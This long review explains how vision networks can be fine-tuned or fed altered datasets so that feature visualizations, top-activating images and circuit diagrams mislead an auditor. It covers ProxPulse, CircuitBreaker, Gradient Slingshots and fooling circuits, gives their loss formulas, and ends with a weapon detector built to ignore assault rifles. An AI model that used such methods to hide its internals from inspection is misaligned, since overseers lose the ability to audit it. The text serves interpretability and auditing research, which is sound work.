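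It is debatable whether the new top images misrepresent the 200 units, because those units did respond more equally to the two groups after the attack, and the images reflect that. The regulator would be wrong to infer that the network had also become fair. The layer has 4,096 units, and the network could still get information about gender from the others or from combinations of units.

### Why the synthetic visualizations stay the same

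Nanfack and colleagues also made synthetic visualizations of the Conv5 channels after the push-down and push-up attacks, and these had hardly changed. One channel's visualization still suggested cats, although most of its top-activating images were now goldfish. The most common difference was a gradual variation in the pattern across the image. The researchers suspect this is because the attack mainly changes the weights of Conv5 itself, which comes after several layers that reduce the resolution.

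This is possible because the two methods search different sets of images for a maximum. Suppose a photograph of a cat activates a channel at 40, while a synthetic image densely packed with cat-like patterns reaches 300. The attack adds a response to goldfish, so that photographs of goldfish now reach 50 and a synthetic goldfish pattern would reach 100. Photographs of goldfish then become the top-activating images, but gradient ascent can still lead to the cat pattern. The losses involve only photographs, so they do not train the channel to respond differently to the images that an optimizer passes through.

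The evidence comes mainly from looking at a small number of channels. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* reports that the average CLIP similarity between the synthetic images of different Conv5 channels was 0.911 after push-up and 0.872 after push-down. The push-up attack may therefore have made the synthetic images slightly more alike, but these numbers do not measure how much any image changed from its original appearance.

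Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that synthetic visualizations are more robust than top-activating images, because their attacks did not target the visualizations. ProxPulse does target them, and it changes both kinds of image at once. Together, these results show only that a unit's top-activating images and its synthetic visualization need not agree. For example, a unit's top images can be goldfish while its visualization is a cat, and neither alone fully describes what the unit does.

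### Corrupting the inspector's images instead of the network

Top-activating images depend on the dataset as well as the network, so an attacker can also change them by altering only the dataset. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) tested this on MILAN and on Network Dissection, which labels a unit by checking which annotated objects or textures coincide with its strongest activations. In the paper's scenario, an auditor lacks suitable images for a specialized task and relies on the developer to supply them.

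Adding random noise to the images changed about 29% of MILAN's descriptions and 6% of Network Dissection's labels in a late layer of VGG-16. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Perturbations designed to change a unit's label had a much larger effect. They lower the unit's activation at pixels that show its current concept and raise it at pixels that show another. Srivastava and colleagues changed Network Dissection's labels for more than 80% of units in the higher layers by making changes too small to see to fewer than 10% of the images. They changed one unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering about 4% of the images. Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than labels for objects, and Nanfack and colleagues similarly found early layers harder to attack.

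An auditor can undo this attack by using clean images, because the network itself has not changed. This would not work against the push-up attack, since the goldfish also appeared among validation images that the attacker had not touched.

Automatic labels could also be vulnerable to changes in the network. CLIP-Dissect, for example, chooses a label by comparing a unit's highest-activating images with a list of words, as *From Colors to Classes* (2025) describes. If most of those images are goldfish, the label may well be "goldfish" too. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests how stable such labels are by repeating the labelling on 100 random resamples of the image set. This can expose a label that depends on a few unusual images, but probably not a push-up attack, because each resample contains on average about 63% of the original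 images, including most of the goldfish.

Language models have a similar weakness, which an attacker can exploit by changing only the input, as in the work of Srivastava and colleagues. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many separate features that researchers then try to interpret. Replacing the word "bounce" with "estate" in a headline about Google's shares moved one feature from rank 9,715 to rank 9.

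## Can one attack change both kinds of picture, and the circuit diagrams built from them?

The goldfish attack changed a channel's top-activating images but hardly affected its synthetic visualization. Gradient Slingshots does the reverse. In either case, an inspector who looked at both kinds of picture could notice the mismatch. ProxPulse, another form of adversarial fine-tuning, changes both kinds at once. Geraldin Nanfack, Michael Eickenberg and Eugene Belilovsky, three of the five researchers behind the push-up and push-down attacks, introduced it in June 2024 in the preprint *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026, with "Adversarial Model Manipulation" in the subtitle changed to "Model Perturbation".

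The three researchers also examined visual circuits, which are diagrams of how a channel builds its response from channels in earlier layers. ProxPulse changed these diagrams surprisingly little, so they designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, to change them.

### How ProxPulse raises a whole neighbourhood

ProxPulse combines a manipulation loss with the same distillation loss as the push-up attack, which keeps the network's output probabilities close to the original ones. The manipulation loss is

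$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{j} \sum_{x^*} \; \max_{\lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \rho} \; \ell_j(x), \qquad \ell_j(x) = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{C}{\lVert f_j(x) \rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $j$ runs over all channels in a layer, $x^*$ over the target images, and $\rho$ is the radius of a small ball around each target. The constant $C$ is about 1,000 times the responses that the original visualizations produced.

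The loss falls as the channel's response grows. With $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, a squared response of 100 gives a loss of about 9.2, 1,000 gives 6.9, and 10,000 gives 4.6. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 2.3 until the squared response comes close to $C$. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising the response, even after it exceeds the original visualization's.

The maximum inside the sum selects the point in the ball with the highest loss, where the channel responds most weakly. If fine-tuning raises the response at that point, the response in the rest of the ball is at least as high. Raising the response only at the target could create a narrow spike that an optimizer would easily miss.

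Finding the weakest point exactly would require a separate search for every channel and target at every training step. The researchers take a single step instead. Close to $x^*$, the loss is approximately linear, so it rises fastest along its gradient, and the worst point in the ball is approximately

$$x^* + \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_j(x^*)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_j(x^*) \rVert}$$

If a two-pixel image has a gradient of $(3, 4)$ and the radius is 0.1, the step is $(0.06, 0.08)$, and the loss after the step is about 0.5 higher than at the target. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at this point. The shortcut comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that lowers the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the network's weights.

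The preprint gives the ball a radius of 0.02, so a change spread evenly over all the values of a 224 by 224 image would move each by only about 0.00005. The smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual visualization procedure shifts the image at random, and a shift of one pixel would normally take it far outside the ball. ProxPulse must therefore have effects well beyond the region it trains on, probably because a network can't respond much more strongly to one photograph without also responding more strongly to other images with similar colours and textures. This would explain how the attack can change the ranking of real photographs as well as the synthetic picture.

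### Results on hidden layers

The main experiments used the same two photographs as targets for every channel in the layer. The table gives averages over channels. The last column is the average CLIP similarity between the synthetic visualizations of different channels after the attack.

| Layer | Accuracy | CLIP-δ | Kendall tau | Similarity between channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet Conv4 | 56.52% → 55.7% | 0.282 | −0.276 | 0.988 |
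| AlexNet Conv5 | 56.52% → 56.0% | 0.364 | 0.746 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-50, an early layer | 80.3% → 79.62% | 0.126 | −0.377 | 0.975 |

Almost every visualization in a layer turned into the same pattern, apart from some that showed only noise, as some do in the original network. Most channels also ended up with the same top-activating images, so an inspector couldn't use either kind of picture to see how the channels differ. Judging by CLIP-δ, the content of the top images in Conv5 changed more than it did after push-down or push-up.

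The new visualizations only loosely resemble the targets. The same targets produced different patterns in Conv4 and Conv5, presumably because the two layers can represent different things. The researchers used two targets because some visualizations barely changed with only one.

They describe the loss of accuracy as less than 1%. This is correct in percentage points, although the loss in Conv4 is about 1.5% of the original accuracy. In Conv5, the errors were spread over most classes instead of a few. The attack also changed both kinds of picture in two larger networks, with photographs of New York and Vienna as targets. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.52% in DenseNet-201 and from 82.284% to 82.27% in ResNet-152.

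The negative Kendall tau values in two of the layers suggest that the attack changed the channels as well as their pictures. The distillation loss does nothing to prevent this.

### Why a rival test gave much worse results

To compare ProxPulse with Gradient Slingshots, Bareeva and colleagues tried ProxPulse on the "wolf spider" output unit of ResNet-50, with the Dalmatian as the target. They used the published settings, then repeated the attack with the weight of the manipulation loss reduced to a ten-thousandth. The last two columns show how well the visualization matches a caption describing each animal.

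| Network | Accuracy | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS to target (lower is closer) | "Dalmatian" caption | "Wolf spider" caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.13% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| ProxPulse, published weight | 58.51% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| ProxPulse, reduced weight | 69.03% | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 75.13% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

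Neither version of ProxPulse produced a picture of a Dalmatian. With the published weight, accuracy fell by almost 18 points, yet the picture matched the spider caption slightly better than before the attack. With the reduced weight, the picture became less like a spider, but its LPIPS distance from the Dalmatian photograph also increased. It is not clear why the weaker attack changed the picture more.

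The ProxPulse preprint reported smaller losses, of less than one point, but its experiments differed from these in several ways, including that it attacked hidden layers. When a hidden channel responds more strongly, the later layers can adapt so that the final probabilities stay almost the same. An output unit has no later layers to compensate. If fine-tuning gives the Dalmatian photograph a very high "wolf spider" score, the network will classify that photograph as a wolf spider, which the distillation loss penalizes. Gradient Slingshots mostly avoids this conflict because the activation at the target only has to be a local maximum, not a high one.

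The ProxPulse formula may also be unsuitable for output units, because it rewards a large squared response and a class score can be negative. If Bareeva and colleagues applied the formula unchanged to the class score, fine-tuning could have reduced the loss by making the score strongly negative at the Dalmatian. Gradient ascent would then move away from the Dalmatian.

The two groups also started from different pretrained ResNet-50 weights, one set with an accuracy of 80.3% and the other with 76.13%. To measure success, the ProxPulse researchers checked whether the channels' visualizations changed and became alike, whereas Bareeva and colleagues measured how closely a visualization resembled a chosen photograph. An attack can easily make visualizations change and become alike without making them resemble a chosen photograph.

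Finally, Bareeva and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. They tried many values of $\alpha$ for Gradient Slingshots on this unit but reported only two for ProxPulse. They kept ProxPulse's other settings, which its developers had chosen for hidden layers. If the Dalmatian photograph was the only target, they also used the single-target version, which the developers had found less effective. The comparison is good evidence that ProxPulse does not work on an output unit without further adjustment, but it doesn't establish which attack would do better on a hidden layer.

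### How researchers find visual circuits

A feature visualization suggests what a channel responds to but not how the network computes the response. Researchers look for a circuit to explain that computation. In one well-known circuit, a channel that detects cars combines earlier channels for windows, wheels and car bodies. Researchers originally found such circuits by hand, ignoring most of the channel's connections without measuring whether they mattered. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) automated the search.

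A convolutional channel's filter is a stack of small grids of weights called kernels, one for each channel in the previous layer. Each kernel connects one earlier channel to one later channel and becomes a line in the diagram. To find the circuit for a chosen channel, called the circuit head, Hamblin and colleagues set most of the kernels leading to it to zero, trying to change the head's responses to a set of images as little as possible. They don't retrain the remaining kernels, because the circuit is supposed to already exist in the network.

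There are far too many combinations of kernels to try them all, so Hamblin and colleagues give each kernel an attribution score and keep the kernels with the highest scores. One of their scores, SNIP, is

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{|k|} \sum_{w \in k} \left| w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} \right|$$

where $|k|$ is the number of weights in kernel $k$ and $f$ is the head's response. Each product estimates how much the response would change if the weight $w$ were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 contributes 2, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 contributes only 0.2. The larger weight matters less here because the head is less sensitive to it.

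Hamblin and colleagues added up the scores over 2,000 photographs, two from each ImageNet class. They also tested a score based on the kernel's output instead of its weights, and one they recalculated while removing kernels in stages. All three scores worked about equally well, and better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights.

A circuit's sparsity is the proportion of relevant kernels that remain, so a sparsity of 1 means the full network and 0.3 means 30% of the kernels. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer kernels, Hamblin and colleagues could remove half of them and still get a correlation above 0.99 between the original and pruned responses for each of the 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers. Some channels need far fewer kernels, and they approximated one in Conv3 with 13 of the 12,864 that lead to it.

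The diagrams show each channel as a feature visualization, which Hamblin and colleagues produce from the pruned network rather than the original. This can change the picture considerably. For example, the 13-kernel circuit mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre, but the channel's visualization in the full network suggested something far more complex.

### Why the circuits survived ProxPulse

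The ProxPulse researchers drew the circuit for channel 37 of Conv5 in AlexNet before and after the attack, showing the four most important channels in each layer. The visualization of channel 37, the head of the circuit, had changed completely. But in every earlier layer, at least half of the channels in the original diagram remained, and most of them looked much the same. For ten randomly chosen channels in Conv5, the rankings of kernels by attribution score before and after the attack were strongly correlated. Results for Conv4 were similar.

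The first diagrams used a sparsity of 1. When the researchers pruned the manipulated network to a sparsity of 0.3, the visualization of channel 37 again resembled the original, and the pattern that ProxPulse had added almost disappeared from the diagram.

One possible explanation is that the scores measure how much each kernel contributes to the head's response to ordinary photographs. A kernel that helps produce the new response to the two targets but matters little for most photographs gets a low score and is among the first removed. The remaining network is mostly the part that the channel used before the attack.

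The researchers conclude that ProxPulse makes only a "minor modification" to the network. That description fits Conv5 better than Conv4, where Kendall tau is negative, so the order of the photographs changed drastically. The Conv4 circuits may have survived partly because the scores use absolute values. A kernel that strongly raises the head's response can score the same as one that strongly lowers it, so the same kernels can remain important while the channel comes to prefer different images.

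Pruning can also change the visualization considerably in a network that nobody has attacked, as Hamblin and colleagues' magenta dot shows. A difference between the pruned and the full picture is therefore not necessarily a sign of tampering.

### How CircuitBreaker reorders the kernels

CircuitBreaker is meant to change the circuit while leaving the head's behavior and visualization as they were. Its manipulation loss has two terms:

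$$\mathcal{L}_A = \ell_j\big(x^* + \epsilon(x^*)\big) + \beta \sum_{i} \sum_{l' < l} \sum_{\hat{k},\, k} \max\!\big(0,\; S_i(\hat{k}) - S_i(k)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ProxPulse loss for the circuit head alone, where $\epsilon(x^*)$ is the single step toward the weakest point in the ball. The target $x^*$ is now the head's original visualization, so this term helps preserve the picture instead of replacing it.

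The right-hand term changes the ranking of the kernels. It compares their scores for each training image $i$ in every layer $l'$ before the head's layer $l$. The kernels $\hat{k}$ are those that ranked highest before the attack, and the kernels $k$ are the others in the same layer. If a top kernel has a score of 9 and two others have scores of 6 and 2, the term adds 3 and 7 to the sum. The term reaches zero only when no original top kernel scores higher than any of the others in its layer. The constant $\beta$ balances the two terms, and the distillation loss again preserves the network's output.

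Fine-tuning can change the ranking of a network's channels without changing the network's behavior if some channels carry similar information. Suppose a head's response is $2a + 0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the responses of two earlier channels that are nearly equal on photographs. If fine-tuning changes the formula to $0.1a + 2b$, the head responds almost as before, but the second channel replaces the first in the diagram. The bank in Anders and colleagues' example used the same kind of redundancy between income and tax.

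The researchers attacked ten heads in each of AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, one head at a time. In a separate experiment, they attacked the first 30 channels of Conv4 together. They judged the results by the four criteria in the table.

| Criterion | One head at a time | 30 heads together |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the head's responses after pruning with its original responses | about as high as without the attack, especially above a sparsity of 0.5 | also high at moderate to high sparsity |
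| Accuracy (originally 56.52%) | practically unchanged | 55.83% |
| Rank correlation of attribution scores before and after | weak, except in the head's own layer | about 0.6 |
| CLIP ratio for the pictures in the diagram | mostly below 1, and about 1 for the head | usually below 1, and about 1 for the head |

After the attack, the diagrams for single heads kept few of their original channels, while the head's visualization stayed similar. One channel in Conv5 seemed to detect circular objects with a vertical axis, and its original circuit contained channels for round outlines and for vertical structure. After the attack, most of the channels in the circuit were different, and the circular pattern was more prominent. The researchers found both diagrams plausible, so an inspector who saw only the later one would have no obvious reason to doubt it. In a test on an early layer of ResNet-50,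 the attack also changed most of the preceding channels but left the head's picture recognizable.

The CLIP ratio in the last row is harder to interpret. It is meant to test whether the pictures in the diagram changed or just moved to other channels, which is the whack-a-mole problem. For each channel in the new diagram, the numerator is the greatest similarity between its new visualization and any original visualization in the layer, and the denominator is the similarity between its new visualization and its own original one. If the numerator covered every channel in the layer, the ratio could never be below 1, because the channel itself would be included. The reported values make sense if the numerator covers only channels in the original diagram. A low ratio then means that the new diagram shows pictures the old one did not contain. But the head is the only channel from its layer in the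 diagram, so its ratio would always be exactly 1, and the evidence that its visualization stayed the same would come from looking at the pictures.

### Whether a changed circuit is a false one

Unlike the attacks on visualizations, CircuitBreaker may leave an accurate account of the network. Gradient Slingshots makes a unit's picture show a Dalmatian while the unit still detects wolf spiders. The new circuit found after CircuitBreaker, however, reproduces the head's responses about as well as the old one did. Fine-tuning may have moved the computation to other channels, and the new diagram would then accurately describe the modified network.

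In that case, the attack instead undermines the assumption that networks with the same architecture and similar performance work similarly inside. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* cites this assumption as a reason to test explanations by modifying the network, and interprets the results as evidence that circuit explanations are neither unique nor stable. An inspector could still wrongly assume that a diagram drawn for one version of a network applies to another.

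### Attacking several circuits at once

CircuitBreaker was less effective when it attacked 30 heads at once, although these are only about an eighth of the 256 channels in Conv4. The kernel rankings still correlated with the original ones at about 0.6. The researchers show two circuits from this experiment, one that changed somewhat and one that changed only marginally. They report that they could not attack several circuits at once as successfully without losing accuracy.

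A probable reason is that the heads share their earlier layers. A kernel in Conv1 can be important for one head and unimportant for another, so the attack may have to lower its score for the first and raise it for the second. The network also has a limited number of spare channels to replace the original ones.

The abstract of the published version of *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* reports that CircuitBreaker lowered the correlation of attribution scores from near-perfect to about 0.6. In the 2024 preprint, about 0.6 is the value for 30 heads together, and attacks on single heads had a stronger effect.

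Circuit discovery has also developed since 2022. Hamblin and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, while *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in vision transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from a single image and finds circuits for individual concepts in networks such as ResNet-50, using a different score for the connections. CircuitBreaker trains against one kind of score, so another might still reveal the original circuit, but only if the network still uses that circuit.

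*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the related problem that circuits depend heavily on the images used to find them. Its method runs an existing discovery algorithm on random subsets of the images to guarantee a stable result. This would probably not help against CircuitBreaker, which changes the network's weights, because the subsets would all tend to yield the same altered circuit.

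## Does the manipulated unit still do the same thing?

Researchers say most of these attacks leave the network's behavior the same, or nearly so. This can mean that the network gives the same outputs on test images, that the unit responds to natural images as it did before, or that responses to unusual inputs are also unchanged. These claims are not equivalent, because a unit can change without affecting the network's outputs, and it can respond differently to other inputs even if its responses to natural images stay the same.

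The table shows what evidence exists for each attack. A dash means that the main experiments include no such test.

| Attack | Network outputs on test images | Unit's responses to natural images | Network outputs on unfamiliar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | accuracy | same by design, unless the classifier errs | share of identical predictions |
| Silent units | accuracy | same by design, below the threshold | share of identical predictions |
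| Gradient Slingshots | accuracy | AUROC, overlap of top-activating images | — |
| Push-down and push-up | accuracy | Kendall tau | — |
| ProxPulse | accuracy | Kendall tau | — |
| CircuitBreaker | accuracy | correlation of the circuit head's responses | — |

### Why accuracy is weak evidence

When Nanfack and colleagues switched off one channel of AlexNet, so that it always output zero and detected nothing, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 more errors on the validation images. The drop was so small because later layers combine hundreds of channels, many of which carry overlapping information. If an attack on a single hidden channel lowers accuracy by 0.2 points or less, accuracy therefore can't show whether the channel works as before or has stopped working.

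High accuracy after an attack on a whole layer shows that the layer still passes on useful information, but not that any particular channel has kept its role.

Accuracy is even less informative about a single output unit. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so if the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 stopped responding, the network would misclassify at most 50 more photographs, which is 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Gradient Slingshots caused 500 more errors when it targeted this unit, at least 450 of them on photographs of other classes. Most of the lost accuracy is therefore damage to the rest of the network, and it doesn't measure how well the unit still recognizes wolf spiders. Accuracy is more sensitive to a unit that responds too strongly, because such a unit can outscore the correct class on any photograph.

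Changes can also cancel out. If fine-tuning corrects 300 of the network's answers and spoils 300 others, 600 answers have changed but accuracy is the same. Comparing the original and fine-tuned networks' predictions image by image reveals these changes.

### Photographs unlike the training images

A model that behaves normally on its data can still behave badly on other inputs. In Anders and colleagues' loan example, the altered score matches the original only if tax is exactly 0.4 times income, as it is for typical applicants, so testing on them would never expose the difference. For an applicant with an income of 50 who paid 19 in tax instead of 20, the altered score would be 1,000 points higher than the original, in which income contributes only 5 points.

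Geirhos and colleagues used two sets of photographs to look for such differences. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but newly collected pictures, on which standard classifiers are roughly 10–15% less accurate. NINCO contains only pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes. No prediction on NINCO can be correct, so the researchers counted how often the original and manipulated networks gave the same answer.

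| Attack | Same prediction on ImageNet-V2 | Same prediction on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Silent units | 10,000 of 10,000 | 5,878 of 5,878 |
| Fooling circuit | 9,952 of 10,000 (99.52%) | 5,797 of 5,878 (98.62%) |

The fooling circuit changed 0.48% of predictions on ImageNet-V2 and 1.38% on NINCO. The rate is probably higher on NINCO because the circuit's classifier learned from ImageNet what natural images look like, so it more often mistakes an unfamiliar photograph for a visualization input. Geirhos and colleagues compare the ImageNet-V2 result with 99.49% identical predictions on the ordinary validation set, but their paper also gives this number as the classifier's accuracy on a test that included synthetic images. The circuit's loss of accuracy on ImageNet suggests that the true figure for the validation set is slightly lower, perhaps 99.4%, which would still be close to the 99.52% on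 ImageNet-V2.

These results are good evidence that the two methods rarely change the class a network predicts for a photograph. They don't cover drawings, screenshots or deliberately perturbed images, which the circuit's classifier might well misroute. They also compare only the predicted class, so a silent unit could have switched on for some NINCO photographs without changing the result.

No attack on synthetic visualizations can preserve a unit's responses to every possible input, because it works by changing the unit's responses to images the optimizer generates while producing the visualization. At most, it can confine the changes to images that nobody would normally give the network.

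### How much the rankings changed

Kendall tau measures the unit itself instead of the network's answers. If there are no ties, it equals the share of image pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. The two shares add up to 1, so

$$\text{share of pairs that switched} = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* reports an average tau of 0.746 for AlexNet's Conv5 after ProxPulse, which means that about 13% of pairs switched order, compared with 1.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. In Conv4, tau was −0.276 and 64% of pairs switched. In the early layer of ResNet-50, tau was −0.377 and 69% switched.

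A moderate fall in tau is hard to interpret because every pair of photographs counts equally. Many photographs barely activate a given channel, and a slight change to its filter can reorder them without affecting what it detects. For the same reason, tau can stay close to 1 after an important change, such as a channel losing all of its top images. Tau also depends only on the order of the responses, so it would stay at 1 if they all doubled.

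Negative values are easier to interpret. Shuffling the images at random would bring tau to about 0, so random disturbance alone can't explain an average of −0.276 or −0.377. On average, the channels now tend to respond more strongly to photographs that used to activate them less. The researchers conclude that the Conv4 channels' behavior probably changed.

A network could keep the same outputs after such a reversal. Suppose a channel responds to photographs with values $a$ between 0 and 10, and a later unit computes $2a$. Fine-tuning could make the channel output $b = 10 - a$ and the later unit compute $20 - 2b$. For a photograph with $a = 7$, the later unit computed 14 before the change. Now $b = 3$, and the later unit still computes 14. The channel's tau is −1, but the network's output is the same. The distillation loss in ProxPulse does not penalize changes like this, but it is unknown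 whether the Conv4 channels changed this way.

### What AUROC can and cannot show

Bareeva and colleagues argue that because ProxPulse preserves only the final output, it is unclear whether it changes an explanation or the unit being explained. Their own attack penalizes changes in the unit's layer. To check that a unit still does its job after this attack, they measured its AUROC for its original class. The "wolf spider" unit had an AUROC of 1.00 before and after the attack. For the ten other ResNet-50 output units, AUROC stayed at 0.99 or 1.00. In ResNet-18, the AUROC of the "gondola" unit fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

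The manipulated units still separate their own classes from others very well, but AUROC can stay high even when a unit changes considerably. The ImageNet validation set contains 49,950 photographs that do not show wolf spiders. At an AUROC of 0.97, on average about 1,500 of these activate the unit more than a given wolf spider photograph does. That average can still be as high as about 250 when AUROC rounds to 1.00. When Bareeva and colleagues weighted the manipulation so heavily that accuracy fell to about 22%, AUROC was still 0.97.

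AUROC also does not distinguish the two attacks that Bareeva and colleagues compare. The "wolf spider" unit had an AUROC of 1.00 after Gradient Slingshots and after both versions of ProxPulse, although each version of ProxPulse lowered accuracy by at least seven points.

The attack changes which photographs most activate the unit, and AUROC does not capture this change. Bareeva and colleagues compared the top 100 test images before and after Gradient Slingshots by dividing the number of images shared by both lists by the number in at least one. For the "wolf spider" unit, the ratio was 0.56, so about 72 of the original 100 images remained. The top image after the attack was a photograph of a Dalmatian, the subject of the target image. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's effect on internal representations needs more thorough analysis.

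### Could the new picture be accurate?

The Dalmatian in first place points to the main objection to calling these attacks deceptive. If fine-tuning makes a unit respond strongly to a Dalmatian, a visualization that shows a Dalmatian may correctly describe the modified unit. Bareeva and colleagues accept the principle behind this objection, saying that an attack may no longer count as manipulating only the explanation if the unit no longer encodes its original concept.

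The usual reply is that people use visualizations to learn how a network handles natural images. Geirhos and colleagues support this with statements from the literature. For example, Erhan and colleagues, who introduced activation maximization in 2009, suggested that the pattern a unit responds to most could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". On this view, a visualization should activate the unit, and its content should also help predict which photographs do.

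One can test whether the picture is accurate in the narrow sense by feeding it to the network and comparing the unit's response with its responses to other inputs. One can test the picture as an explanation by checking whether photographs with the same content activate the unit strongly. The results of these tests differ between attacks.

In the *Mona Lisa* fooling circuit, the synthetic picture does activate the altered unit. But given a photograph of the painting, the circuit would classify it as a natural image and output the original unit's response. The synthetic picture therefore shows an input that activates the altered unit, but it is misleading about how the unit responds to natural images.

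With Gradient Slingshots, the picture can fail even in the narrow sense, because the target only needs to be a local maximum and many photographs may activate the unit more. The Dalmatian is mostly wrong as an explanation of the "wolf spider" unit. Only one of the validation set's 50 Dalmatian photographs was among the 100 images that activated the unit most, whereas a Dalmatian detector would have responded strongly to many more of them. But that one photograph was not the attacker's target image, so the unit's new response extends beyond the target to at least one real photograph. Manipulating the weapon detector had a similar side effect, since its direction then separated penguins from other images slightly better than before.

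The objection is strongest for the fine-tuning attacks that change the top-activating images. After the push-up attack, channels in Conv5 responded more strongly to goldfish, including in goldfish images that the attacker had not used. The new top images therefore correctly show that the channels respond to goldfish, but they mislead because they leave out everything else the channels respond to.

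ProxPulse changed the channels in Conv4 so much that their old pictures might no longer describe them correctly. But the new pictures can't adequately describe the layer either. Almost all of them show the same pattern, yet the network still classifies 55.7% of photographs correctly. If all the channels detected the same thing, the layer would pass on little more information than one channel does, and accuracy would presumably be much lower. So the channels must still differ in ways that their pictures don't show.

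### Two definitions of unreliability

Geirhos and colleagues define unreliability in words and then in symbols, but the two definitions are not equivalent. The verbal definition requires two units with the same behavior and different pictures, such as one unit before and after an attack. The formula requires the converse:

$$\exists\, u, v: \quad m(u) = m(v) \ \text{ and } \ u \not\sim v$$

Here $m(u)$ is the visualization of unit $u$, and $u \not\sim v$ means that units $u$ and $v$ behave differently although they have the same visualization.

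Two examples show why the difference between the verbal definition and the formula matters. Suppose a method draws exactly what a unit detects but adds a border in a random colour. Two identical units could get different pictures, so the method is unreliable by the verbal definition, even though anyone who ignored the border could read the pictures correctly. Only the formula excludes a method that produces a plain grey square for every unit. That method is useless, but it passes the verbal definition because it never gives identical units different pictures.

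The verbal definition describes how an attacker can change a picture without changing the unit, while the formula describes why an inspector has difficulty working back from a picture to a unit. The formula is also very easy to satisfy, because one picture can't record everything a unit does. For example, two units might respond most strongly to the same image of a feather and differ only in how they respond to grass.

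The fooling circuit meets both definitions. On photographs, the altered unit behaves like the original unit despite having a different picture, and its picture matches that of the attacker's unit, which behaves differently. The silent units also meet both, apart from small differences between their pictures. Each altered unit keeps its behavior but gets a new picture, and 512 units with different behavior share nearly the same picture. ProxPulse in Conv4 supports only the formula, since most channels ended up with almost the same picture but did not keep their original behavior. Gradient Slingshots approximately meets the verbal definition, insofar as AUROC and the remaining top images show that behavior is unchanged.

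### What follows for networks that nobody has altered

A single successful attack refutes the general claim that a unit whose visualization shows feathers must be a feather detector, but it doesn't show how often that inference fails in unaltered networks. Gradient Slingshots is closer to the ordinary case than the fooling circuit is, because it shows that a network with a standard architecture can contain a misleading unit. But that network was trained specifically to have such a unit, and the experiment gives no evidence that training for accuracy alone would produce similar weights.

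Geirhos and colleagues, who doubt that their attack scenario is often plausible, also studied normal networks. They compared activations in each layer of an unmodified Inception-V1. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a class's visualizations differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. They also proved that knowing only which inputs activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, does not guarantee better predictions of its other responses than always guessing the midpoint between those two extremes.

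The theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units that are so hard to predict. They also discuss a 2021 experiment on normal networks by Borowski and colleagues, which had more favourable results. Participants saw visualizations of what most and least activated a unit, then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, although the task was easier than predicting responses in general, because one photograph produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem, since people can still be right about particular units. They know of no way for an observer to tell in advance which units those are.

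## Would an auditor be deceived, and what would reveal the manipulation?

Auditors often have to judge networks that someone else trained. Feature visualization could help, because it may show what a network has learned without making auditors guess which inputs to test. Geirhos and colleagues cite two publications that recommend it. A 2019 survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed integrating it "into the testbeds for AI applications", and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and colleagues, proposed it as an auditing tool. Bareeva and colleagues add that researchers have used activation maximization to find neurons linked to undesirable behavior and to detect backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker can trigger with a particular input.

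After their own attacks succeeded, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for an auditor who did not train the model, such as a regulator. They still consider it useful for exploration. On a conference poster about the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend it for generating hypotheses, not confirming them. If a unit's visualization looks like a penguin, for example, that is a good reason to test the unit on photographs of penguins, but it doesn't establish that the unit detects them. They also advise combining visualizations with other evidence, including real images from a dataset. They warn that even this combination may be unreliable, because Nanfack and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the top-activating images too.

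### A weapon detector that ignores rifles

Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector with a fault that an audit could miss. They trained a small classifier on top of the unchanged image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The classifier learned to detect weapons in photographs, but they labelled every assault rifle in its training data as "not a weapon". The detector recognized nearly all other weapons but missed every assault rifle in the test.

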